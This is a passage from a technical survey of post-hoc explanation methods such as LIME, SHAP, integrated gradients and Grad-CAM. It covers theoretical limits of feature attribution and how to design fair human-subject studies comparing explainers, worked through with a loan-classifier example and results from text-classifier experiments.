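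Even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead a reader who wants to know how changing a feature would change the score. Another patient has a fever but no cough, and scores 0. Her SHAP values are +10 for the fever and −30 for the missing cough, which add up to −20 because she scores 20 points below average. A reader might infer from the positive value that curing the fever would lower her score, but it would stay at 0. LIME gives her fever a coefficient of 0, because the tree outputs 0 for both of the copies LIME can make of her, with and without the fever. However, LIME only removes symptoms in this set-up, so its explanation doesn't show that developing a cough would raise her score to 80.

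A contribution can give the exact answer to a "what if" question if the reference input is the changed case. With "fever but no cough" as the only reference, SHAP gives the first patient's cough 80 points, as integrated gradients does, and she would lose those 80 points without the cough. But people normally run SHAP against a whole population. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) similarly distinguishes SHAP's comparison with a background distribution from an explanation of the change from one specific input to another. A reader therefore has to know the reference input before using the numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose that studies report the reference input along with the other mathematical choices behind an attribution.

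### Explainers as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why these numbers differ by treating the explainers as versions of one procedure. Each looks for the simple model g that best imitates the complex model f around an input x₀:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

G is a set of simple models, which here are weighted sums. ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how badly g approximates f on the changed inputs, and E averages it over the neighbourhood.

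Han and colleagues prove that eight explainers fit this description and differ only in their neighbourhood and loss. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features off and match the model's outputs. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, adds random noise instead of switching features off. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, add small random amounts to the features and match the model's slopes. Integrated gradients and gradient times input scale the whole input towards zero and also match slopes. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the description, and the proof doesn't cover TreeSHAP directly.

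The scheme separates two kinds of explanation that can give the same number for yes-or-no symptoms. Suppose a loan model adds 3 points for every year in the applicant's current job, and she has been there for 10 years. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give her job tenure 3, the effect of one more year. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input give it 30, the effect of all ten years compared with none. LIME's coefficient is still a slope, but for a variable that is 1 for her ten years and 0 for none. For the patient with both symptoms, each feature equals 1, so the weight equals the weight times the input.

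Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G could achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation imitates the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d. For the fever-and-cough tree, d is 20 points, and the wide LIME fit has exactly that worst-case error. The narrow fit is exact on three combinations of symptoms and off by 80 points on the fourth.

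They illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy. For each prediction, they changed the features that an explainer had ranked as least important and measured how much the output moved. Less movement meant a better explainer. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. LIME was in the same group as integrated gradients, so the way the features were changed mattered more here than the type of access each explainer had to the model.

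They advise choosing an explainer that would recover the model's weights exactly if the model were a weighted sum. For continuous data, this favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. The advice is sensible for a reader who wants slopes, but it counts against a method that reports 30 as the total effect of ten years in a job, which may be what the reader wanted.

The two kinds of number become interchangeable when a model is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider attributions that add up to the difference from a reference input, give zero to features the model ignores, and add across models. For a smooth model, they show that any such attribution equals

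slope × (feature's value − its reference value) + remainder

A feature's contribution is the model's slope times the feature's distance from its reference value, plus a remainder. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so a reader can recover the slope by dividing the contribution by that distance. For a strongly curved model, the remainder can be larger than the rest of the contribution. If small changes to the model can cause only limited changes in the attribution, the remainder is at most a constant times the model's greatest curvature.

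### When contributions can't reveal local behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) proves a much stronger negative result about attributions that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete attribution adds up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. A linear attribution treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

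For example, suppose a model scores patients by body temperature alone. The reference temperature is 37°C and the patient's is 39°C. In one version of the model, the score rises steadily from 20 at 37°C to 80 at 39°C. In another, it rises from 20 at 37°C to 100 at 38°C, then falls by 20 points per degree, so it is also 80 at 39°C. A complete attribution gives temperature 80 − 20 = 60 points in both versions. If the patient cools by half a degree, her score falls to 65 in the first version and rises to 90 in the second. A reader who sees only the attribution can't tell whether cooling would lower or raise her score.

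Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. They show that for any behaviour near the input and any number a reader might see, some model has that behaviour and gets that number. The proof needs three conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input. They expect the result to extend to features with more than a few distinct values.
- Some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about.
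- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

Now suppose a reader has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with temperature here" and "it falls". Sensitivity and specificity are the reader's chances of being right when each is true, taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is

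specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit. So in general, a reader can't infer from a positive contribution that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a contribution of zero that changing the feature would have no effect.

The theorem doesn't cover the fever-and-cough tree, whose features have only two values. It also doesn't cover LIME, which doesn't satisfy completeness, or plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, while SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing.

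One objection is that the theorem requires success on every possible model, including strange ones that training might never produce. Taimeskhanov and Garreau similarly describe it as showing what happens when the assumptions are too general. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated this objection by analysing a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. They found that, under their conditions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong about the local direction at least a quarter of the time.

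They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions for two tasks. The first was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would increase the output. The second was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but not reliably, and no method clearly beat guessing on images.

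That seems a good answer to the objection, at least for tabular data, but it may not apply to every version of LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues made copies of the input by adding random noise to each feature, so their version is close to C-LIME and produces slopes. A version that switches features off might have done worse. On images, they treated individual pixels as features, whereas LIME normally explains whole patches, so those results are weak evidence about the heatmaps that LIME users see.

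Their practical suggestion is to decide on the question and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters nearby, a user can try n random values of it. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking ten pixels for a watermark effect with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. Checking the patient's cough takes only one. LIME already makes that run, but a wide kernel then blends the result with those from the other copies.

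### How far an explanation narrows down the model

The SHAP values still contain useful information, even though subtracting 30 from 80 gave the wrong answer. Suppose the doctor knows that the symptoms are independent and equally common, but doesn't know the tree. Let a, b and c be the unknown scores for fever only, cough only and neither. The SHAP values add up to 60, so the average score is 80 − 60 = 20 and a + b + c = 0. The two values are equal, so a = b. Scores of 0, 0 and 0 fit, but so do 20, 20 and −40. If the doctor also knows that scores can't be negative, only the zeros remain, and the doctor can correctly answer the question about the cough. The narrow LIME fit gives a = b = 0 directly but doesn't determine c.

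Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this idea into a definition. They start with all the models a reader considers possible, keep those that match the known prediction, and then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. An explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. An explanation that rules out a few odd models without reducing this complexity is not informative.

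By this standard, SHAP values are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can keep these fixed and still give almost any output for other inputs. This extends the negative results to trees, whose stepped outputs don't meet Bilodeau and colleagues' conditions as written. SHAP values become informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth.

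Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if there are known limits on both the gradient and how fast it changes. A gradient still accurately predicts the effect of a very small change to the input, but without such limits a reader doesn't know how small the change must be. Anchors are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, unless the rule holds without exception.

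Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. This conclusion is stronger than the proofs require. Trees in real ensembles have limited depth, and the definition covers only whether the set of models becomes less complex, not by how much. The theorems also concern a single explanation, while a reader may have many, such as the 16 explained examples in Hase and Bansal's test. Still, with d features, a SHAP explanation gives d equations for 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages. With 20 features, that is 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknowns, so most of what a reader concludes must come from other knowledge about the model.

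### Where the model looks and what it uses there

Readers can't learn from a feature attribution what property of the input the model responds to. If temperature gets 30 points in a patient's explanation, the reader doesn't learn whether the model's threshold is 37.5°C or 38.9°C. Readers learn even less from attributions for images, where the features are locations rather than named quantities.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that a network trained to recognise squares might use the whole square, its straight sides or just its corners. They also trained a network on images where objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful heatmap could show that the network ignored the centre, but not which property of the edge objects it used.

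Zhang and colleagues then built a network by hand so that they would know the right answer in advance. The network counts pixels of certain colours and reports which of those colours is most common. Its correct heatmap marks all the coloured patches. A reader could reasonably infer from this heatmap that the network recognises the patches' shapes, and would then wrongly expect its output to change if the patches changed shape but kept their colours and sizes.

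Treating an attribution as evidence about the world outside the model is also risky. Suppose a model predicts disease using a thermometer that reads too high in warm rooms, and corrects the reading by subtracting an amount based on room temperature. Room temperature then gets a non-zero attribution even if it has no connection with disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP all give such variables non-zero attributions. The attribution is accurate about the model, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that room temperature is linked to disease. Correlated features create a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that if two of them are equally useful, any model that ranks one higher has an equally accurate counterpart with the opposite ranking.

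Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found a similar ambiguity in networks trained to predict how authentic people would think an image looked. Several types of network predicted the ratings well, but their heatmaps generally agreed only weakly, so a heatmap from one successful network was poor evidence of the cues that people use. VGG-type networks mainly tracked image quality rather than authenticity. The researchers established this by comparing the networks' predictions with separate human ratings of quality, not by examining the heatmaps.

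## How should a fair comparison be designed?

To compare LIME with TreeSHAP, the bank could have some loan officers study LIME's lists and others study TreeSHAP's, then test how well each group understands the classifier. If the test is badly designed, officers might score well by copying an answer from the explanation, or by knowing a lot about loans, without understanding the classifier.

### What each task measures

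| Task | What the person sees | What the person has to give | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, explanation visible | A new input with its explanation | The model's output | The person can work out the output from the explanation |
| Forward simulation, explanation hidden | A new input, after studying other inputs with explanations | The model's output | The person has learned something that carries over to new inputs |
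| Counterfactual simulation | An input with its output and explanation, and a changed version | The output for the changed version | The person can tell which changes matter |
| Guessing the class from evidence | Only the highlighted words | The class | The words point clearly to one class |
| Choosing the better of two models | One input, explained for both models | The better model | The explanations expose a weak model |
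| Finding a planted bias | Explained outputs from a model with a known fault | The fault | The explanations expose that fault |
| Editing an input | An input and its output | A change that alters the output | The person knows a change that works |

Forward simulation can give different results depending on whether people can see the explanation or have to remember it. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave people a small decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of both. Each tree or list approximated a whole neural network instead of explaining one output. On data about mushrooms, people with the tree predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they had to remember it, but hiding the weights made no significant difference.

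Counterfactual simulation needs a rule for questions the explanation doesn't help with. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies natural-language explanations, counts only the changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. People don't always agree on which inputs those are. One explanation implied that the model compares lifespans but didn't mention turtles or sharks, and annotators disagreed about whether it implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?"

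Scoring only the answered questions can also favour explanations that rarely apply. Suppose one explainer implies an answer to 10 questions out of 100 and 9 of those answers are right, while another implies an answer to 80 and 60 are right. The first scores 90% and the second 75%. If people must answer all 100 questions and guess the rest with 50% accuracy, the first explainer's users get 54 right and the second's get 70. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question for this reason, and their rule seems better for comparing explainers.

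Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had people guess a text's class from the highlighted words alone. They used only texts the network had classified confidently, and an explainer earned points when people guessed the network's class, even if that class was wrong. This task can penalise an accurate explanation of a faulty model. The newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" to recognise atheism, but nobody who saw only that word would guess "atheism".

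Asking people to choose between two models works better for finding faults, as long as the researchers know which model is worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni weakened the review classifier by cutting its training short, and a classifier of scientific abstracts by training it on narrow topics, such as only quantum physics for the physics class. Both networks in a pair predicted the same class, so people couldn't choose by looking at the predictions.

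A planted bias also gives the researchers a known answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph, such as snow or grass. They asked people to predict the classifier's outputs rather than name the fault, since someone who has noticed the background can predict its mistakes. Studies that do ask people to name the fault should include a model without one, or a person who always reports a problem will get a perfect score.

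In the editing task, Rawshan and colleagues told people to flip the network's output by changing one attribute as little as possible. Chance performance is hard to calculate because it depends on how many edits would succeed, so it has to be measured with a group that sees no explanations.

The choice of task can determine which explainer performs best. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports that robust explanations, which stay similar for similar inputs, worked best for counterfactual simulation, while faithful ones worked best for spotting forbidden features. Short explanations worked best for forward simulation under time pressure. The bank should therefore choose a task that matches what its officers will do. If they need to anticipate decisions on new applications, forward simulation with hidden explanations is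 the closest match. If they advise rejected applicants, counterfactual simulation or editing is closer.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Leakage happens when people can get the model's answer from an explanation without learning how the model works. Colin and colleagues imagine an explainer that encodes only the prediction. Anyone who could see its explanations during the test would answer every question correctly without understanding the model.

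Leakage is a serious problem for comparisons because real explainers leak by different amounts. For the patient with fever and cough, TreeSHAP's two values of 30 and the average of 20 add up to the exact score of 80, while LIME's wide-kernel formula gives 60. If people could see these explanations during the test, TreeSHAP would do better just because its numbers add up to the output. A Grad-CAM heatmap has no meaningful total, but if a photograph contains a cat and a dog, a bright patch over the dog reveals the predicted class.

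To compare explainers fairly, researchers should explain some inputs and test people on others. In counterfactual simulation, where people predict the model's output for a changed input, they can keep the explanation in view because it belongs to the original input. Hase and Bansal made sure that each changed input had a 50% chance of keeping the original output, so always answering "no change" wouldn't help.

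Even then, the predicted probability in the LIME display leaks some information. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, a probability of 0.52 would suggest that a small change could flip the prediction, while 0.97 would suggest that it couldn't. A group without explanations would lack this clue unless the researchers also showed it the model's score. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a fraud-detection study with a baseline that showed the score without explanations.

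### Guessing the truth instead of the model's output

People can often predict a good model's output from what they already know about the subject, because the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal's network for predicting income was correct on 83.5% of its test cases. A person who could always tell who earned more than $50,000 would therefore predict the network's output correctly 83.5% of the time, without knowing anything about the network.

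Hase and Bansal avoided this by using equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. For the bank, these are correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct rejections and wrong rejections. An officer who predicts the model's decisions by judging every application correctly then scores only 50%. Equal numbers of approvals and rejections aren't enough, because the model could still be right about most of them.

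Another option is to choose a subject that people know little about. Colin and colleagues balanced correct and wrong predictions for photographs of animals, but not for leaves from two plant families that lay people were unlikely to recognise. Rawshan and colleagues interviewed 24 students and called the network's outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that the students would not rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

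The drawback of balancing is that the test contains far more of the model's mistakes than people would normally see. Suppose officers correctly predict 90% of the classifier's right decisions and 50% of its wrong ones. They would score 70% on a balanced test, but about 83% (0.835 × 90 + 0.165 × 50) on ordinary applications with a classifier that is right 83.5% of the time. The balanced score is better for comparing explainers, but researchers should report the separate rates for right and wrong decisions so that readers can work out the everyday score.

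Colin and colleagues also criticise Hase and Bansal for showing people the true labels while they studied the examples. They argue that the labels serve no purpose and can bias people towards judging the input instead of the model. An auditor with access to past loan outcomes would have those labels, so the bank might reasonably include them in a test for auditors. If it does, it should give them to every group.

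### Practice and memory

In their forward test, Hase and Bansal tested each person twice on the same new inputs, first after studying 16 examples without explanations and then after studying them again with explanations. They attribute any improvement to the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that people may have improved because they had already seen the material.

Users may improve on a repeated test through practice alone. This is a good objection to claims that an explainer helps at all, but a weaker one to comparisons between explainers. Suppose practice adds 4 points in every group, LIME adds 6 and Anchors adds 1. The groups improve by 10 and 5 points, so the difference between them is still the correct 5 points. This works only if every group benefits equally from practice. Testing another group twice without showing it explanations would measure the practice effect directly.

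*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar order for counterfactual simulation, with one prediction before the explanation and another after it. This order is safe when the predictor has no memory of its first prediction, but people remember theirs, and it can influence their second.

Colin and colleagues put different people in each condition. According to Rong and colleagues, slightly over 55% of the user studies in their survey did the same, while around 30% put each person through every condition. The second design needs fewer people, and researchers can vary the order to spread the effects of practice evenly across conditions. But whatever the order, people will remember what they learned from the first explainer. An officer who learns from TreeSHAP that the classifier relies on the risk grade will still know it when she moves on to LIME. Separate groups are therefore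 better when both explainers describe the same model.

Memory can also distort the results. Hase and Bansal didn't let people look back at the 16 examples during the test, and some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned. An explainer with simple displays could do well in that test because its displays are easy to remember, even if a more detailed explainer would be more useful at work, where people can look back at the explanations.

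Colin and colleagues kept the five most recent examples on the screen while people predicted outputs for new images. This reduces how much people have to remember without giving away the answers, because the examples show different images. They also included one of the studied images in each test as an attention check. Its answer was still on the screen, so they excluded anyone who got it wrong.

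### Differences in format

Two explainers can differ in how much they show as well as in what they calculate. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested LIME with single words and their adaptation of Grad-CAM with phrases of two to four words. Three phrases could therefore contain up to twelve words, compared with three for LIME. If people did better with the phrases, the extra context could be the reason.

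They partly solved this by making a single-word version and a phrase version of LRP, DeepLIFT and the random baseline. Comparing LIME with single-word LRP is therefore much fairer than comparing it with Grad-CAM, and comparing the two versions of LRP estimates how much the format matters.

Colin and colleagues argue against making explanations equally simple, because they consider complexity an important property of an explainer and think removing it makes comparisons unfair. This makes sense for someone choosing between finished tools. But a researcher who wants to know whether access to a model's internals helps people should remove differences unrelated to access. For example, the researcher can set LIME to show six features and show only the top six from TreeSHAP.

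Accuracy should be treated differently from format. Rawshan and colleagues wanted to compare rules with weights as ways of presenting information, so they chose their test cases so that the tree and the weights each agreed with the network 90% of the time. In a comparison of LIME with TreeSHAP, forcing both to be equally accurate would remove one of the differences the bank wants to measure.

Bar charts that look alike can show different kinds of numbers, such as slopes from a narrow LIME fit and contributions from TreeSHAP. Researchers need to teach each group what its numbers mean and check that participants have understood.

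Equal exposure can also mean several things. Hase and Bansal gave every group 16 explained examples and let people read at their own pace. They point out that a study could instead equalise reading time or the computing time spent on the explanations. Giving each group the same number of examples is probably simplest for the bank, as long as the researchers record how long people spend on them.

### Explanations of different models

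On the income data, the network built into Hase and Bansal's prototype method was 81.9% accurate, compared with 83.5% for the network that LIME explained. Two networks with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes, and one can be easier to predict than the other.

The simplest way to compare explainers fairly is to use the same model for all of them. When an explainer is part of its own model, researchers should test each model with a group that sees no explanations, and report the improvement as well as the final score. Suppose people predict model A's outputs correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, and model B's outputs 75% of the time without and 78% with. The final score is higher for B, but the explanations improved predictions by 10 percentage points for A and only 3 for B.

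### Why both kinds of control are necessary

If researchers compare explainers only with each other, one will score highest even if none of them helps. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend including a group that sees no explanations, to measure how much people can learn from the inputs and outputs alone.

A control explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model. A comparison needs one because people may pay more attention when a chart or heatmap accompanies each example. Colin and colleagues used maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni highlighted random words or phrases. The bank could make a suitable control by attaching the six numbers from a real explanation to randomly chosen features.

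Suppose officers score 60% without explanations, 66% with the control and 67% with LIME. Of the 7 points LIME appears to add, 6 come from having any list to look at. Now suppose the control confuses people, so its group scores 52% while the LIME group scores 60%. LIME beats the control by 8 points but is no better than showing no explanation. With only one of these comparison groups, researchers would misread one of the two cases.

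Colin and colleagues found that people did slightly worse on the husky and wolf task with the control than with no explanation, and they suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But on the leaf task, people did slightly better with the control. Both differences were small for groups of around 30, so the suggestion is tentative.

A random control can be informative. Random words from an enthusiastic review will often include "great" or "loved", so people can guess the class from them. In that task, the control measures how well people can guess from an arbitrary selection of words, and a real explainer has to do better.

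Chen and Talwalkar recommend that comparisons include a form of help that doesn't explain the model. In one of their studies, people matched documents as a stand-in for matching papers with reviewers. Highlighting relevant passages that the two documents shared worked better than explaining the matching model. Anyone who tests only explainers could miss a simpler tool like this.

### The Utility score

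Colin and colleagues summarise an explainer's effect with a ratio:

Utility-K = accuracy after studying K examples with explanations / accuracy after studying K examples without explanations

Accuracy here means how often people correctly predict the model's output. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did worse with them.

Their participants studied five examples at a time and took a short test after each set. For Grad-CAM on the husky and wolf task, the results were:

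| Examples studied | With Grad-CAM | Without explanations | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

The overall Utility score is 1.34, the average of the three ratios. Colin and colleagues define it as the area under the curve of Utility-K, but their published figure matches the plain average. Calculating the area with the usual trapezium rule and dividing it by the length of the curve would give 1.33.

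A ratio makes it easy to rank explainers within one experiment, but it is a poor way to compare experiments. The same 10-point improvement gives a ratio of 1.20 from a baseline of 50%, but only 1.13 from a baseline of 80%. The highest possible ratio also falls as the baseline rises, from 1.80 at 55.7% to 1.25 at 80%.

The ratio of 1.39 also doesn't account for guessing. With two classes, people get 50% by chance, so the first group without explanations scored only 5.7 points above chance, while the Grad-CAM group scored 27.6 points above it, almost five times as much.

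Every explainer in an experiment is compared with the same baseline group. If that group happens to do badly, every Utility score goes up. The ranking of LIME and TreeSHAP after a given number of examples would stay the same, because both scores are divided by the same baseline accuracy, but both would look more helpful than they were. Researchers should therefore publish the accuracies along with the Utility scores.

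### How many people are enough?

Suppose the bank expects officers to score 80% with one explainer and 70% with the other. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one if it is real. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent answers each group needs:

n = [ 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

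Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, the two terms in the brackets are 1.20 and 0.51. Their sum squared is about 2.93, and dividing by 0.10² gives about 293 answers per group. For accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75, the study needs about 1,094 answers per group, nearly four times as many, because the difference is half as large.

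Answers from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much answers from one person resemble each other. If each person gives m answers, the total has to increase by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 16 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5. Each group then needs about 733 answers, or 46 people, for the bank to detect the 10-point difference, and about 2,735 answers, or 171 people, to detect the 5-point difference.

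Asking more questions helps less than recruiting more people. With 32 answers each, the factor rises to 4.1 and the bank still needs 38 people per group. It would need at least 30 per group however many questions it asked. The bank should check the assumed correlation of 0.1 in a pilot study, because at 0.3 it would need 101 people per group with 16 answers each.

These figures suggest that existing experiments can detect only large differences. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per condition, each answering 21 test questions. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each condition provides the equivalent of about 210 independent answers, enough to detect a difference of roughly 12 points. Hase and Bansal's 95% margins were about 8 to 13 points for each explainer's effect. If two effects each have a margin of 9 points, the difference between them has a margin of nearly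 13 points, so a 5-point advantage for one explainer would be too small to detect.

The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. If everyone answers the same 16 questions, the result may depend on those particular questions, however many people take part. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both people and questions when they calculated their margins of error. A larger pool of questions, with each person answering some of them, would reduce the problem.

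Excluding participants can bias an otherwise careful comparison. Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and excluded 300 who failed a comprehension test. Screening is sensible, but if one explainer's instructions are harder, more people in its group will fail and those who remain will be unusually able. Researchers can avoid this by screening people before assigning them to groups. They can also report how many people leave each group afterwards.

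### A specification for the bank

The following design would compare LIME with TreeSHAP on the bank's loan classifier.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model | One tree ensemble, unchanged throughout |
| Groups | No explanation, control explanation, LIME and TreeSHAP, with different people in each |
| Study phase | 16 applications with the classifier's decision and score, plus an explanation in three of the groups |
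| Display | Six features in the same bar chart, with instructions on what the numbers mean |
| Main test | Predict decisions on 16 new applications, with no scores or explanations for them and the studied examples still on screen |
| Second test | Predict decisions on changed versions of other explained applications, half of which keep the original decision |
| Questions | A shared pool of 64 for the main test, with equal numbers of correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct rejections and wrong rejections |
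| People | Loan officers, screened before random assignment |
| Group size | 46 to detect a 10-point difference, 171 to detect a 5-point difference |
| Main result | LIME's accuracy minus TreeSHAP's on the main test, with a 95% confidence interval |

The group sizes assume the bank plans one main comparison. If it also compares each explainer with no explanation, and divides the 5% risk equally among the three comparisons, it needs 62 people per group to detect a 10-point difference. It should register the comparisons and exclusion rules before collecting data, so it can't later choose the analysis with the most favorable result.

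Recruiting 184 loan officers may be difficult, but students wouldn't be adequate substitutes if the bank wants to know about loan officers. Hase and Bansal's participants had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, which could make numerical explanations easier for them to use.

The bank also has to fix the explainers' settings in advance, including LIME's kernel width and number of samples and TreeSHAP's reference applicants. LIME needs enough samples for the top six features to stay the same when the random seed changes. The bank should then check how much the two sets of lists overlap. If most of the lists are nearly identical in both sets, the two groups will study almost the same material, and the bank will learn little about the explainers from similar scores.

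A clear win for TreeSHAP could still come from its use of Shapley values rather than its access to the trees. Before recruiting anyone, the bank can check this by running TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP on the study applications, using the same reference applicants and setting TreeSHAP to treat the features as independent. If the two methods produce matching lists, a win for TreeSHAP would be evidence for Shapley values over LIME's coefficients, not for reading the model's internals.

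## Which explanations help people understand text classifiers?

Of the experiments on text, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's is closest to the bank's design because all its explainers worked on the same neural network. Its 488 participants did three tasks. LIME clearly outperformed the other explainers on only one, and people could do well on that task without learning how the network works.

### One network, nine explainers

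The network is a small convolutional network that replaces each word with a list of 200 numbers, then slides 150 filters along the text. Of these filters, 50 cover two words at a time, 50 cover three, and 50 cover four. Each filter passes on only its strongest response, which reduces the text to 150 numbers, each from one phrase. Two further layers turn those numbers into a probability for each class.

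This structure allowed Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni to build two new model-specific explainers. Grad-CAM-Text adapts Grad-CAM from images to text. For each filter k, it multiplies the filter's strongest response vₖ by the gradient of the class score y, counting negative gradients as zero:

Eₖ = max(∂y/∂vₖ, 0) × vₖ

A word's score is the sum of Eₖ over all the filters whose phrase includes it, and a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. Grad-CAM-Text lists the highest-scoring phrases that don't overlap. Suppose one filter picks out "not fit" with an effect of 6, and another picks out "did not fit" with an effect of 4. "Did" scores 4, while "not" and "fit" score 10 each. "Did not fit" therefore scores 24 and ranks above "not fit", which scores 20. An extra word can never lower a phrase's total, so longer phrases tend to rank higher.

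The other new explainer trains decision trees to imitate the layers that follow the filters. Each split checks whether one filter's response is above a threshold, and the explanation consists of the phrases behind the splits on the text's path. A phrase counts as evidence for the predicted class if its filter usually responds most to that class, and as counter-evidence otherwise. The trees imitated the layers well but not perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of 0.85 on product reviews and 0.89 on scientific abstracts. The review trees had more than 5,500 nodes each, too many for anyone to read usefully, but participants saw only the phrases from one path.

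The remaining explainers were LIME, which listed single words, and LRP, DeepLIFT and random selection, each in a word version and a phrase version. Participants saw each explainer's top three words or phrases, although the trees often produced fewer.

The network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with an F1 score of 0.90, and abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics, with an F1 score of 0.94. For each task and dataset, the researchers chose 100 texts, half of which the network had misclassified. For the reviews, 367 crowdworkers took part, with three answering each question. The abstracts required some background knowledge, so 121 graduates and postgraduate students in technical subjects took part, with one answer per question and about 22 answers per person.

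### Guessing the class from the evidence

In one task, people saw only the evidence and guessed which class the network had chosen. The task used only texts that the network had classified with more than 90% confidence. Scores run from −1, when every answer is confident and wrong, to 1, when every answer is confident and right.

| Explainer | Shows | All reviews | Misclassified reviews | All abstracts | Misclassified abstracts |
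|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Words | .69 | .64 | .70 | .64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | Phrases | .65 | .66 | .53 | .41 |
| Decision trees | Phrases | .64 | .59 | .51 | .32 |
| LRP | Phrases | .26 | .08 | .44 | .39 |
| DeepLIFT | Phrases | .23 | −.01 | .38 | .28 |
| DeepLIFT | Words | .21 | .04 | .26 | .16 |
| LRP | Words | .13 | −.01 | .26 | .16 |
| Random | Phrases | .12 | .12 | .29 | .25 |
| Random | Words | .06 | .02 | .07 | .04 |

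If everyone answered confidently, a score of .70 would mean that 85% of the guesses were right. A confident random guess averages 0 on the dataset with two classes but −.33 on the abstracts, which have three, so the same score is further above chance on the abstracts.

LIME's lead over Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees is statistically significant only on the abstracts. Its lead over LRP and DeepLIFT is much larger, and the choice between showing single words and phrases can't explain it. LRP scored .13 and .18 higher with phrases than with single words, so showing only single words probably lowered LIME's scores. On both datasets, LIME scored at least .44 higher than the other explainers that showed single words.

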